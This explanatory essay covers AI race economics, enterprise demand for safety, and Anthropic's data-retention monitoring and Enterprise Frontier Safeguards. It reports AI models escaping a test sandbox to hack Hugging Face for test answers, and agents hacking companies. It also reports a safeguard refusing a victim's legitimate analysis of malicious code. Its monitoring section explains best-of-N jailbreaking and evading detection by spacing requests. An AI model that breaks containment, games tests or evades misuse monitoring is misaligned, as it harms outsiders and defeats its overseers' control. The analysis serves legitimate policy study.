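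Competition can also make firms too slow to launch. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 60%, private tests catch 75% of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. If both launch now, each earns 10. If only one does, it earns 4 and the other earns 16, because the firm that waited learns from its rival's experience whether its own product is safe. So each waits for the other to take the risk, and they earn 6.9 apiece. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The delay costs the firms money, but everyone else may benefit if an accident would do far more harm than the firms would pay for.

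For a firm without competitors, they find that private and social incentives match when

$$\frac{D}{L} = 1 + C$$

where $D$ is the total harm from an accident, $L$ is what the firm pays and $C$ is the benefit to customers for each unit of the firm's profit. If total harm is 300 and customers gain 50 for every 100 of profit, the right liability is 200. Charging the firm all 300 would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. The same condition works for two firms that decide together. It doesn't stop competing firms from racing, which would also require a smaller first-mover advantage or less similar products.

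Choi and colleagues leave out safety budgets, though a developer that could buy better tests might not have to choose between launching safely and launching early. Their main game also leaves out price competition.

### A catastrophe that nobody escapes

In that game, a firm with a safe product profits when its rival has an accident. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider an accident that would ruin everyone. In their model, developers compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, to improve its chance of finishing first, and safety, to make a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more developers, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner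 and is more dangerous.

Once the market passes a critical size, developers keep racing even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 40% chance of earning the winner 100 and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 100. Winning is then worth −20 on average. Letting an equally reckless rival win is worth −60, because the company faces the same danger with no chance of the prize.

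Economists disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would discourage racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a game in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the danger is low, racing is the only possible outcome. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with the threshold, and if it is high, keeping pace is the only possible outcome.

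Two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold would both earn more by keeping pace when

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the yearly disaster risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate. Safety advances at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed, and $\alpha - \beta$ is how fast each firm's profit grows when both race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety advances at 40% of top speed, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing once the risk exceeds 6% a year. Even above that level, they may still race if each expects the other to. Restraint is also harder when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can then gain a longer lead before its rival responds.

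The two firms must also trust each other to be rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a related game and finds that every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while high trust makes an endless race very unlikely.

Developers in these games race to win the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to measure the two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of that reduction to removing the contest for the prize.

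These figures are only illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes developers race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%.

More surprisingly, Gan finds that if every developer raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Gan also expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do nothing to slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

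Customers are almost absent from these games. Gan omits customer revenue from the developers' payoffs, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a firm's profit rises with its capabilities but not with its safety. So we can't use either game to estimate how much a large buyer could slow the race by refusing to buy from a reckless developer.

### Can reputation make up the difference?

Economists who study product safety typically reply to these arguments that buyers who learn about accidents will avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, as Askell and colleagues summarise it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years should therefore protect its reputation. Enterprise buyers fit this description quite well, since many renew contracts, talk to one another and lose money when a product fails.

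The reply works best against information asymmetry, provided that failures come to light quickly. Return to the safe systems worth 100. Suppose buyers pay that price to a developer they trust and abandon it for good once they catch it selling unsafe systems. The developer earns 10 a year on each system by staying safe, or 40 by secretly dropping the safety work. If $d$ is the yearly chance that buyers find out and $r$ is the developer's discount rate (the yearly return it could earn elsewhere), staying safe pays when

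$$\frac{10}{r} \geq \frac{40}{r+d}$$

which simplifies to $r \leq d/3$. If buyers are certain to find out within a year, any discount rate below 33% is low enough, and most companies would qualify. If they have a one in ten chance, the rate must be below 3.3%, and at one in a hundred it must be below 0.33%, which almost no company could meet. Reputation should therefore discipline a developer whose assistant invents fees every day. It will do much less about a weakness that an attacker might exploit once in a century.

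External harm is harder for reputation to correct. In the first example, 75 of the 100 units of harm fell on outsiders, so the company would spend the right amount on safety only if an accident cost it another 75 in lost business. If the public traces only a third of such accidents to the company responsible, each traced accident would have to cost it 225. Customers who weren't hurt would have to leave. Some may, out of principle or because they fear being next, but Askell and colleagues cite evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is not simple.

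In Spence's case, the careless businesses already know what the feature does and have accounted for their own losses. They don't value the feature much, so a better reputation for safety would not persuade them to pay more for it.

Reputation can even encourage developers to race to market. Choi and colleagues point out that the first firm's larger market share may partly reflect buyers' preference for a product that has already proved safe in use. Buyers who want a track record then favor the firm that launched first and happened to avoid harm. A more cautious developer has no such record, even if its product did better in private tests.

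Older industries offer mixed evidence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that Ford's president liked to say "Safety doesn't sell" while imported cars were gaining share in the American market. It also says rivalry and time pressure led to MCAS, the flight control system on Boeing's 737 MAX that contributed to two fatal crashes. Airlines are about as expert and as exposed to loss as any buyers could be, but their repeat business didn't prevent the crashes.

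Drug companies also gain a great deal by launching early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, industry standards, liability and market forces, including reputation, have together made drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. These pressures do little to prevent the catastrophe in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' game, because it might leave no customers to switch to a competitor.

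### What developers actually do

These arguments explain how a market could underinvest in safety, but it is much harder to show that a particular developer has cut its safety work because of a rival. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) found significant gaps in how companies validate, standardise and carry out risk management, and named creating incentives for effective action as a central challenge. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that company practices had become more structured, but that evidence that they work in the real world was still limited. With little incident reporting or monitoring, outsiders could not easily tell how consistently companies followed their own procedures. It is even harder for them to tell whether a competitor's launch made a company skip a test.

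Most of the available evidence is therefore testimony. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. One of them, who is anonymous, predicted that market forces would push firms to release AI models they privately believed would probably cause outsized harm. Choi and colleagues quote a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and described constant pressure there to set aside what mattered most. His account is more direct because he worked at a developer, but the quoted passage doesn't attribute the pressure to competitors or customers.

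## Do buyers say they value safety, and do their choices show it?

Researchers can study how much enterprise buyers value safety by asking them to rank it against price and performance, offering them choices between products that differ in price and safety, or looking at what they buy. Ranking surveys are cheap to run, but respondents can call safety important without giving anything up. Purchases involve real money, but buyers are also paying for speed, accuracy and a familiar brand, so it is hard to isolate how much they pay for safety. Choice experiments measure willingness to pay most directly, though nobody appears to have published one on AI safety that covers enterprise buyers.

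### What buyers tell surveyors

Most of the surveys come from companies with a stake in the market. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) has invested in Anthropic, and heise's *Changing of the guard* reports the firm's figures on why customers switch. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, has invested in OpenAI. It published one survey in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and the next in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). Gartner Digital Markets and G2 run websites where businesses review software. *AI Adoption in Software Market* (Jain, 2026) reports Gartner's survey, and Supply Chain Dive reports one by G2, which also published a set of interviews about AI pricing.

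| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, June–July 2025 | About 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and funded start-ups | Reasons for switching provider | Performance 61%, price 36%, security and compliance 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2025 | 100 chief information officers in 15 industries | Criteria for choosing a model | Security and cost had gained ground on accuracy and reliability |
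| Wang and colleagues, published January 2026 | 100 senior executives at very large companies | Reasons for preferring closed models | Pace of improvement, lack of in-house AI talent, data security |
| Jain, August 2025 | 3,385 people involved in buying business software, in 11 countries | Main challenges in adopting AI | Using AI effectively 43%, security 38%, compatibility 37%, funding 22% |
| Supply Chain Dive, April 2025 | 1,169 business decision-makers | Changes in how they buy software | Most had stricter requirements for AI products, and over two-thirds would pay more for AI that proved its value |
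| G2 interviews | Business software buyers | What justifies paying more for AI | Efficiency 84%; revenue growth, risk reduction or strategic advantage 10% |

None of these results separately measures how much buyers care about harm to outsiders. Data security and compliance mainly affect the buyer, and people who named "security" as a challenge were probably thinking of their own systems.

Menlo's figures seem to show a sharp fall in interest in safety, but the earlier and later figures cover slightly different categories and may come from different respondents. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's November 2024 report, in which 46% of organisations gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new language model, ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). About eight months later, security and compliance stood at 22% and performance at 61%.

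The fall could also mean that safety had become a minimum requirement. Suppose a bank refuses to consider any developer that trains on its data. Every developer on its shortlist meets that condition, so the bank chooses between them on performance and gives performance as its reason, even though safety was essential to the sale. The stricter requirements in G2's survey fit this account. Buyers who behave this way give developers a strong reason to meet the minimum but little reason to spend more on safety.

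Surveys from almost the same weeks also differ on how much performance matters to buyers. One of Andreessen Horowitz's respondents told Wang and colleagues that all the models did most tasks well enough, so price had become much more important. Menlo Ventures found that customers consistently chose the most capable models over cheaper ones. Different samples may explain some of the gap. Menlo surveyed people building AI applications, including at start-ups, and they may need more capable models than a large company's internal help desk does.

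The clearest sign that buyers would pay for a safety feature comes from G2's interviews. Among buyers who discussed accuracy, 56% said it was worth paying materially more for when the stakes were high, 23% would pay only a modest premium, and 20% regarded it as something any product should have. One director of sales operations said they would pay at least double for a tool that made a tenth as many errors. But 27% called a 20% premium for AI features a dealbreaker, and the interviews recorded what buyers said they would pay, not what they actually paid. The errors they had in mind would also harm the buyer's own company, such as a mistake in a regulatory filing.

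### Putting a price on safety

A choice experiment shows people a series of invented products and asks which they would take. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used one to study what users want from AI systems, and sets out the theory behind the method. Each product has some value to the chooser, which economists call its utility. The chooser picks the product with the highest utility, and repeated choices let researchers work out how much each attribute adds or takes away. In a simple case,

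$$U = \beta_s \times \text{safety} + \beta_p \times \text{price} + \text{other attributes}$$

where safety is 1 if the product has a certain safety feature and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_s$ is how much the feature adds to utility, and $\beta_p$, which is normally negative, is how much each extra dollar takes away. The willingness to pay for the feature is then

$$\text{WTP} = -\frac{\beta_s}{\beta_p}$$

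Suppose companies are choosing an AI assistant with a monthly price per employee, and the experiment gives $\beta_s = 0.9$ and $\beta_p = -0.15$. Their willingness to pay for the safety feature is 0.9/0.15, or $6 per employee per month. The feature raises utility by 0.9 and a $6 price increase lowers it by the same amount, so a typical buyer wouldn't care whether it got both or neither. In the most common statistical version of the method, about 65% of buyers would choose the safer assistant if it cost $2 more, 50% if it cost $6 more, and 35% if it cost $10 more.

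The same calculation works for performance. If each percentage point of tasks completed adds 0.3 to utility, buyers would give up three percentage points to get the safety feature.

An average willingness to pay of $6 could describe a market where everyone would pay about $6, or one where half would pay $12 and half nothing. A developer that sells one product at one price needs to know which, because in Spence's argument the quality it chooses depends on the customers closest to leaving. Researchers can estimate how much willingness to pay varies among buyers if they observe enough choices from each one.

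Choices in such experiments are usually hypothetical, so people may exaggerate how much they care. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a bidding procedure that removes most of the reason to exaggerate. Participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least what the service cost to provide could buy it at that cost, and the others got nothing.

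Suppose a subscription is worth £5 to someone. If they bid £2 and the price is £3, they miss a bargain. If they bid £8 and the price is £7, they pay £7 for something worth £5 to them. They do best by bidding £5, because the bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay. The experiment was about personalised AI, but the same procedure would work for two assistants that differed only in a safety feature.

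*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) is more relevant to safety. Its participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data, and the average bid was close to the label's theoretical value. People who chose to use the service bid more for the label than those who didn't, the opposite of what theory predicted. This suggests that providers could recover the cost of better data security, though real labels rarely offer a perfect guarantee.

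Trust in AI may affect whether people will pay for it more than how much they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), each additional unit of trust was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to about 60%. Among people who would pay something, trust had no significant association with the amount. If companies behaved the same way, a developer with a safer reputation would gain customers more easily than it could raise its price.

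The people in these experiments were considering services for their own use. A company's purchase may need approval from lawyers, security staff and a finance department, and the person who signs the contract usually spends somebody else's money. So we can't estimate what a company would pay by multiplying an individual's bid by the number of employees.

### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

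Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that buyers already reward safety. He told Fortune that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, sales to enterprises cover the cost of some of the work that protects people other than the buyers.

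Anthropic has won customers. Ramp, which issues company payment cards and pays suppliers' bills, tracks which AI developers its American customers pay. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* found that 34.4% of these customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had hardly changed.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic's models were better at writing software. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's mid-2025 share at 42% of the coding market, twice OpenAI's, and 32% of all enterprise use. Executives in Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey said they adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because the models' capabilities were improving rapidly. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers in that survey were using one of its two newest models. Okta, which manages employees' logins, also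 traces the surge in new AI accounts from spring 2025 to the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending it could assign to a department in October 2026.

The mix of companies that bought from Anthropic also suggests that coding was the main attraction. Wang and colleagues found the highest adoption in 2025 among software companies and start-ups, whereas we might expect banks and hospitals to have adopted most if safety had been the main attraction. This is only a rough test, since heavily regulated companies tend to adopt most new technology late. Anthropic's customers also moved to new models very quickly, which left little time to check whether a new model was as safe as the old one. According to Menlo Ventures, within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of them were using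 Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%.

Estimates of market share vary by source. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, found Anthropic ahead. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found in its 2026 survey that OpenAI still took about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Both may be right, because Menlo measured usage and included start-ups, while Andreessen Horowitz measured spending at large companies only.

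The coding explanation also overlaps with Amodei's claim that enterprises want controllable models. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files is both bad at coding and hard to control, so a company that pays for a better one is partly paying for safety. The coding evidence therefore doesn't refute his claim, but it suggests that enterprises want control to protect themselves. The figures give no evidence that any buyer chose Anthropic because its models were less likely to help other people build weapons.

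### How easily buyers can leave

Customers' preference for safety puts little pressure on a developer if they can't switch to another vendor. In Menlo Ventures' survey, only 11% of respondents had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% hadn't changed models.

Agents may be making it harder for buyers to switch developers. Companies told Wang and colleagues that they write long instructions and build guardrails around one model, and can't be sure that these will work with another. A buyer's own safety work can therefore tie the buyer to a developer, even if that developer later becomes careless.

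Others think switching is easy. Ramp called the cost of moving between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools minimal. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low, but they expect developers to raise those costs deliberately by selling more than the model. Many large companies don't need to switch outright. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey, 81% were using or testing three or more families of models. Such a company can move its most sensitive work from one developer to another and keep paying both, so a count of customers would miss the shift.

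### Price and cheaper models

Buyers have shown much more clearly that they care about price than that they care about safety. In mid-2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that after a month the model made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much and made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's share of spending had stalled at 11% two months after release.

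Ramp concluded that Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for performance. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some companies have since made a cheaper model the default for all staff. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and the end of the summer, from $1.15 to $0.68, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes one finance chief whose company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

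Some buyers now let software choose the model. Ramp (2026) launched a service that sends each request to the cheapest model that meets a required level of performance, and said its customers had cut their costs by 40% on average. Ramp therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that companies overpay for AI. A developer gains nothing from a safer model under this selection rule unless the customer counts safety as part of performance.

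The cheapest options are often *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Companies have been slow to adopt them. Menlo Ventures found that open models handled 13% of enterprise AI work in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier, partly because they performed worse than closed models and companies were reluctant to buy access from Chinese developers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses payments to platforms that host many models as a rough measure of open-weight use. The share of businesses spending money on AI that paid such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. In June, 96.4% of the businesses paying these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding to what they already had.

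Concern about data can lead buyers to choose either open or closed models. Large companies told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that they used open models partly because they could keep their data on their own computers. In the 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that data security was one of the main reasons for preferring closed models. The choice makes a large difference to outsiders because a developer can watch for misuse when customers reach a model through its own service, but can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. A company that moves to an open-weight model to protect its own data may be helping to pay for a product with less protection for everyone else.

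### What buyers did after the break-ins

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*, the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* reports that Anthropic disclosed days later that its agents had also hacked companies after engineers mistakenly gave them internet access.

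These incidents are a rare test of whether buyers punish a developer for harm to outsiders, because Hugging Face suffered the damage, while OpenAI's ordinary customers lost nothing.

Ramp's figures show no sign that those customers left. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product, and the sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The table starts in May because Ramp changed its method that spring, so earlier figures aren't comparable (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, 2026).

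| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Anthropic's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | 1.5 |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 3.8 |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | 3.2 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

OpenAI's share was flat before the disclosure and rose slightly after it. Its best month was September, when Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* recorded a gain of 1.12 percentage points. Anthropic's lead grew in July and August, but it had grown faster in June. Anthropic's gains slowed in August and September, after it disclosed its incidents, but growth slowed across the whole market too.

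A count of paying customers would miss a company that halved its use of OpenAI's models. This matters because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Ramp found almost no growth in spending on tokens in August and September. This is weak evidence of caution, because businesses used more tokens over the same period and Ramp attributes the flat spending mainly to falling prices. Kharazian reports that token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, had the biggest gain in customers that month, which Kharazian credits to its coding product and a popular consumer agent.

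Buyers who wanted to avoid OpenAI also had no obvious alternative, since its main competitor had just admitted to similar incidents. Restrictive contracts are a less likely reason that buyers stayed, because businesses told Ramp that the contracts restricted them very little and that customers were negotiating from a strong position. We can't tell how fast OpenAI would have grown without the break-in, so the figures rule out a large loss of customers but not a small one.

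One company did change models because of the incident. Hugging Face, the victim, wanted to use a leading American model to help analyse the attack, but safeguards meant to protect outsiders blocked the model from processing the malicious code. Express Computer reports that Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which also let them keep the attacker's data on their own systems.

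Other buyers may have responded by tightening their own controls. Security professionals in ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* thought companies were taking the risks of agents more seriously but weren't abandoning agents. One advised blocking agents' outgoing traffic at the network level and giving them passwords that expire within hours. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports seven technology leaders' concerns for 2027, which also included agents' permissions and the need to retest when a model changes. Several of ITWeb's professionals work for companies that sell security products, so they may overestimate demand. If they are right, the incidents increased spending on safety, but much of the money will go to security firms and buyers' own staff instead of to developers.

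### Separating safety from capability

Even if many customers switched models, their reasons would be hard to identify, because developers tend to change several things at once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and beat it on two benchmarks. West Virginia University (2026) noted that Anthropic had also dropped the 30-day data retention that some customers had objected to, and that the new model's safety classifiers intervened about 85% less often. A company that switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 might have wanted any of these changes, so sales figures for the two models can't show how much the safety measures had put customers off.

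A choice experiment could separate the effects by varying each attribute independently. Researchers would recruit people who approve AI contracts and show them pairs of models with randomly assigned prices, success rates and safety features. One feature might halve the risk that a hidden instruction makes the buyer's own agent leak data, and another might halve the risk that a different customer uses the model to attack a hospital. If the coefficients on these features were 0.9 and 0.15, and the price coefficient were again −0.15, buyers would pay $6 for the feature that protects them and $1 for the one that protects others. To discourage flattering answers, the researchers could pick one choice at random and make the buyer carry it out, as *PRISM-X* did with its bids.

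A developer could run a more realistic test by offering all its customers the same model, with an optional safety feature at a randomly chosen extra charge of $2, $6 or $10. With capability held constant, the share who accepted at each price would show how demand for the feature falls as the price rises. This test would suit data protection and stricter limits on agents, which a developer can switch on for one customer at a time.

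Researchers could measure whether safety information affects purchases by sending a random half of buyers the results of an independent test of how well each developer's models resist misuse. Both groups would be offered the same models at the same prices, so any difference in what they bought would come from the information. Switching off protections against weapons or cyberattacks for a random half of customers would be reckless.

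## What happened when customers objected to Anthropic's safety monitoring?

In June 2026, Anthropic told customers with zero data retention that they would have to give it up to use its most capable models, because it wanted to search stored conversations for signs of misuse. Many customers objected, and by late November Anthropic had released a system that leaves the stored data under the customers' control. This is more direct evidence that buyers can change a safety feature than any survey provides.

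### The June rule

The rule took effect on June 9 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general sale, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models, then would delete them unless a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them longer.

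Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The storage rule affected organisations that had zero data retention, whether they bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep zero retention for older models, but had to turn on storage to use the new ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

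Anthropic said it would not train on the data. A small group of approved employees could read a conversation only if automated systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The software they used prevented copying and recorded each access in a log they couldn't alter.

### Why detection needs stored conversations

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest system administrator might ask any of these questions.

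Suppose an attacker controls one account in a million and sends requests of a type that attackers make three times as often as honest customers do. After one such request, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are still only three in a million, so blocking it would almost certainly punish an innocent customer. If a monitoring system can see 15 such requests together, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds become

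$$\frac{3^{15}}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 14$$

or about 14 to 1 in favour of an attack. A system that discards each request after checking it goes back to one in a million every time.

Stored conversations also expose *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, 200 of them have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. The attack is hard to miss across 200 similar requests, although a single failed attempt looks unremarkable.

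Theft of a customer's login details is hard to spot for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests can each look ordinary and stand out only against the account's normal traffic. In September, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

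These examples justify keeping data for some time, but not specifically for 30 days. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic never argued for that number and hasn't disclosed how much traffic its monitoring examines at once. An attacker might evade detection by spacing requests far enough apart.

### Why buyers objected

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, most of the customers Anthropic consulted understood the value of data retention, but many in regulated industries found it hard to use models that required it. When a new company holds a bank's sensitive data, for example, the bank has to tell its own customers about the company, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing the data.

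Human review was another obstacle because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. A bank's own reviewers have the necessary training and clearance, but Anthropic's employees might not.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the models its own staff could choose in Copilot, its AI assistant, because the rule conflicted with the company's zero-retention standard. Microsoft continued to sell the model to customers.

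Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real danger to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI declined to follow Anthropic. On August 19 it said it would keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system as automated software that looks for patterns across conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a suspected problem, but not what anyone wrote, and uses this to decide whether to act against the account.

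News that Anthropic would change its policy came out the next day. CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* cites a source who said the company had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers. If so, OpenAI's offer didn't prompt the redesign, though the offer may have made finishing it more urgent.

Some large companies had meanwhile limited their use of Anthropic's models. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* relays a report of September 14, based on unnamed sources, about three of them:

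- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own products.
- Nvidia kept Anthropic's models for less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

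The Information's original report, *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, attributes these decisions to fear that developers could learn from their customers' intellectual property. OpenAI faced the same suspicion after claims that it might have trained on user data to help solve a mathematics problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, but customers can't easily check that. A customer that keeps its own logs has less need to rely on the developer's promise.

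### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Conversations remain in storage for 30 days, but different people control them.

| | June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations sit | With Anthropic, or with the cloud platform for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's own cloud storage account |
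| Who holds the encryption keys | Eligible customers could add their own | The customer |
| Who can read flagged conversations | A few approved Anthropic employees | The customer's security team |
| What Anthropic sees after an alert | The flagged conversation | Information about the alert, without the conversation |

Suppose a thief steals a bank engineer's login details and uses the bank's account to plan a break-in at another company. The thief's prompts and Claude's answers go into storage the bank rents from a provider such as Amazon, and the system promptly deletes its temporary copies. The bank encrypts the stored data with its own keys and decides who may open it.

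The cloud service then runs Anthropic software that makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, Anthropic's Jon Turow told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. If a scan finds a suspicious pattern, the software creates a report called a Safety Case. The report gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The bank's security team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

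Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and the price of using the model stays the same. The bank pays its cloud provider to store, read, write and transfer the data. Turow expected these fees to be "immaterial". Staff time may cost more because, as Help Net Security notes, the customer must now find people to deal with the alerts.

Large banks strongly influenced the design. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the biggest US banks, worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and keys, what automated review could see and when a person might look. The head of security at Wells Fargo said the result was "exactly what we asked for". Salesforce, Stripe and the investment firm Bridgewater tried the system in private testing.

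More than 100 customers took part, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, but they weren't a representative sample. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. A small law firm without a security team might have preferred that Anthropic review the alerts.

The system wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this arrangement to customers' internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement at any time, so it is not the irrevocable guarantee Palantir wanted.

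On November 23, Anthropic released the first version as a public beta, which eligible customers could use while development continued. It worked for customers who bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, and support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. Businesses outside the programme remained under the June rule.

### The complaint about refusals

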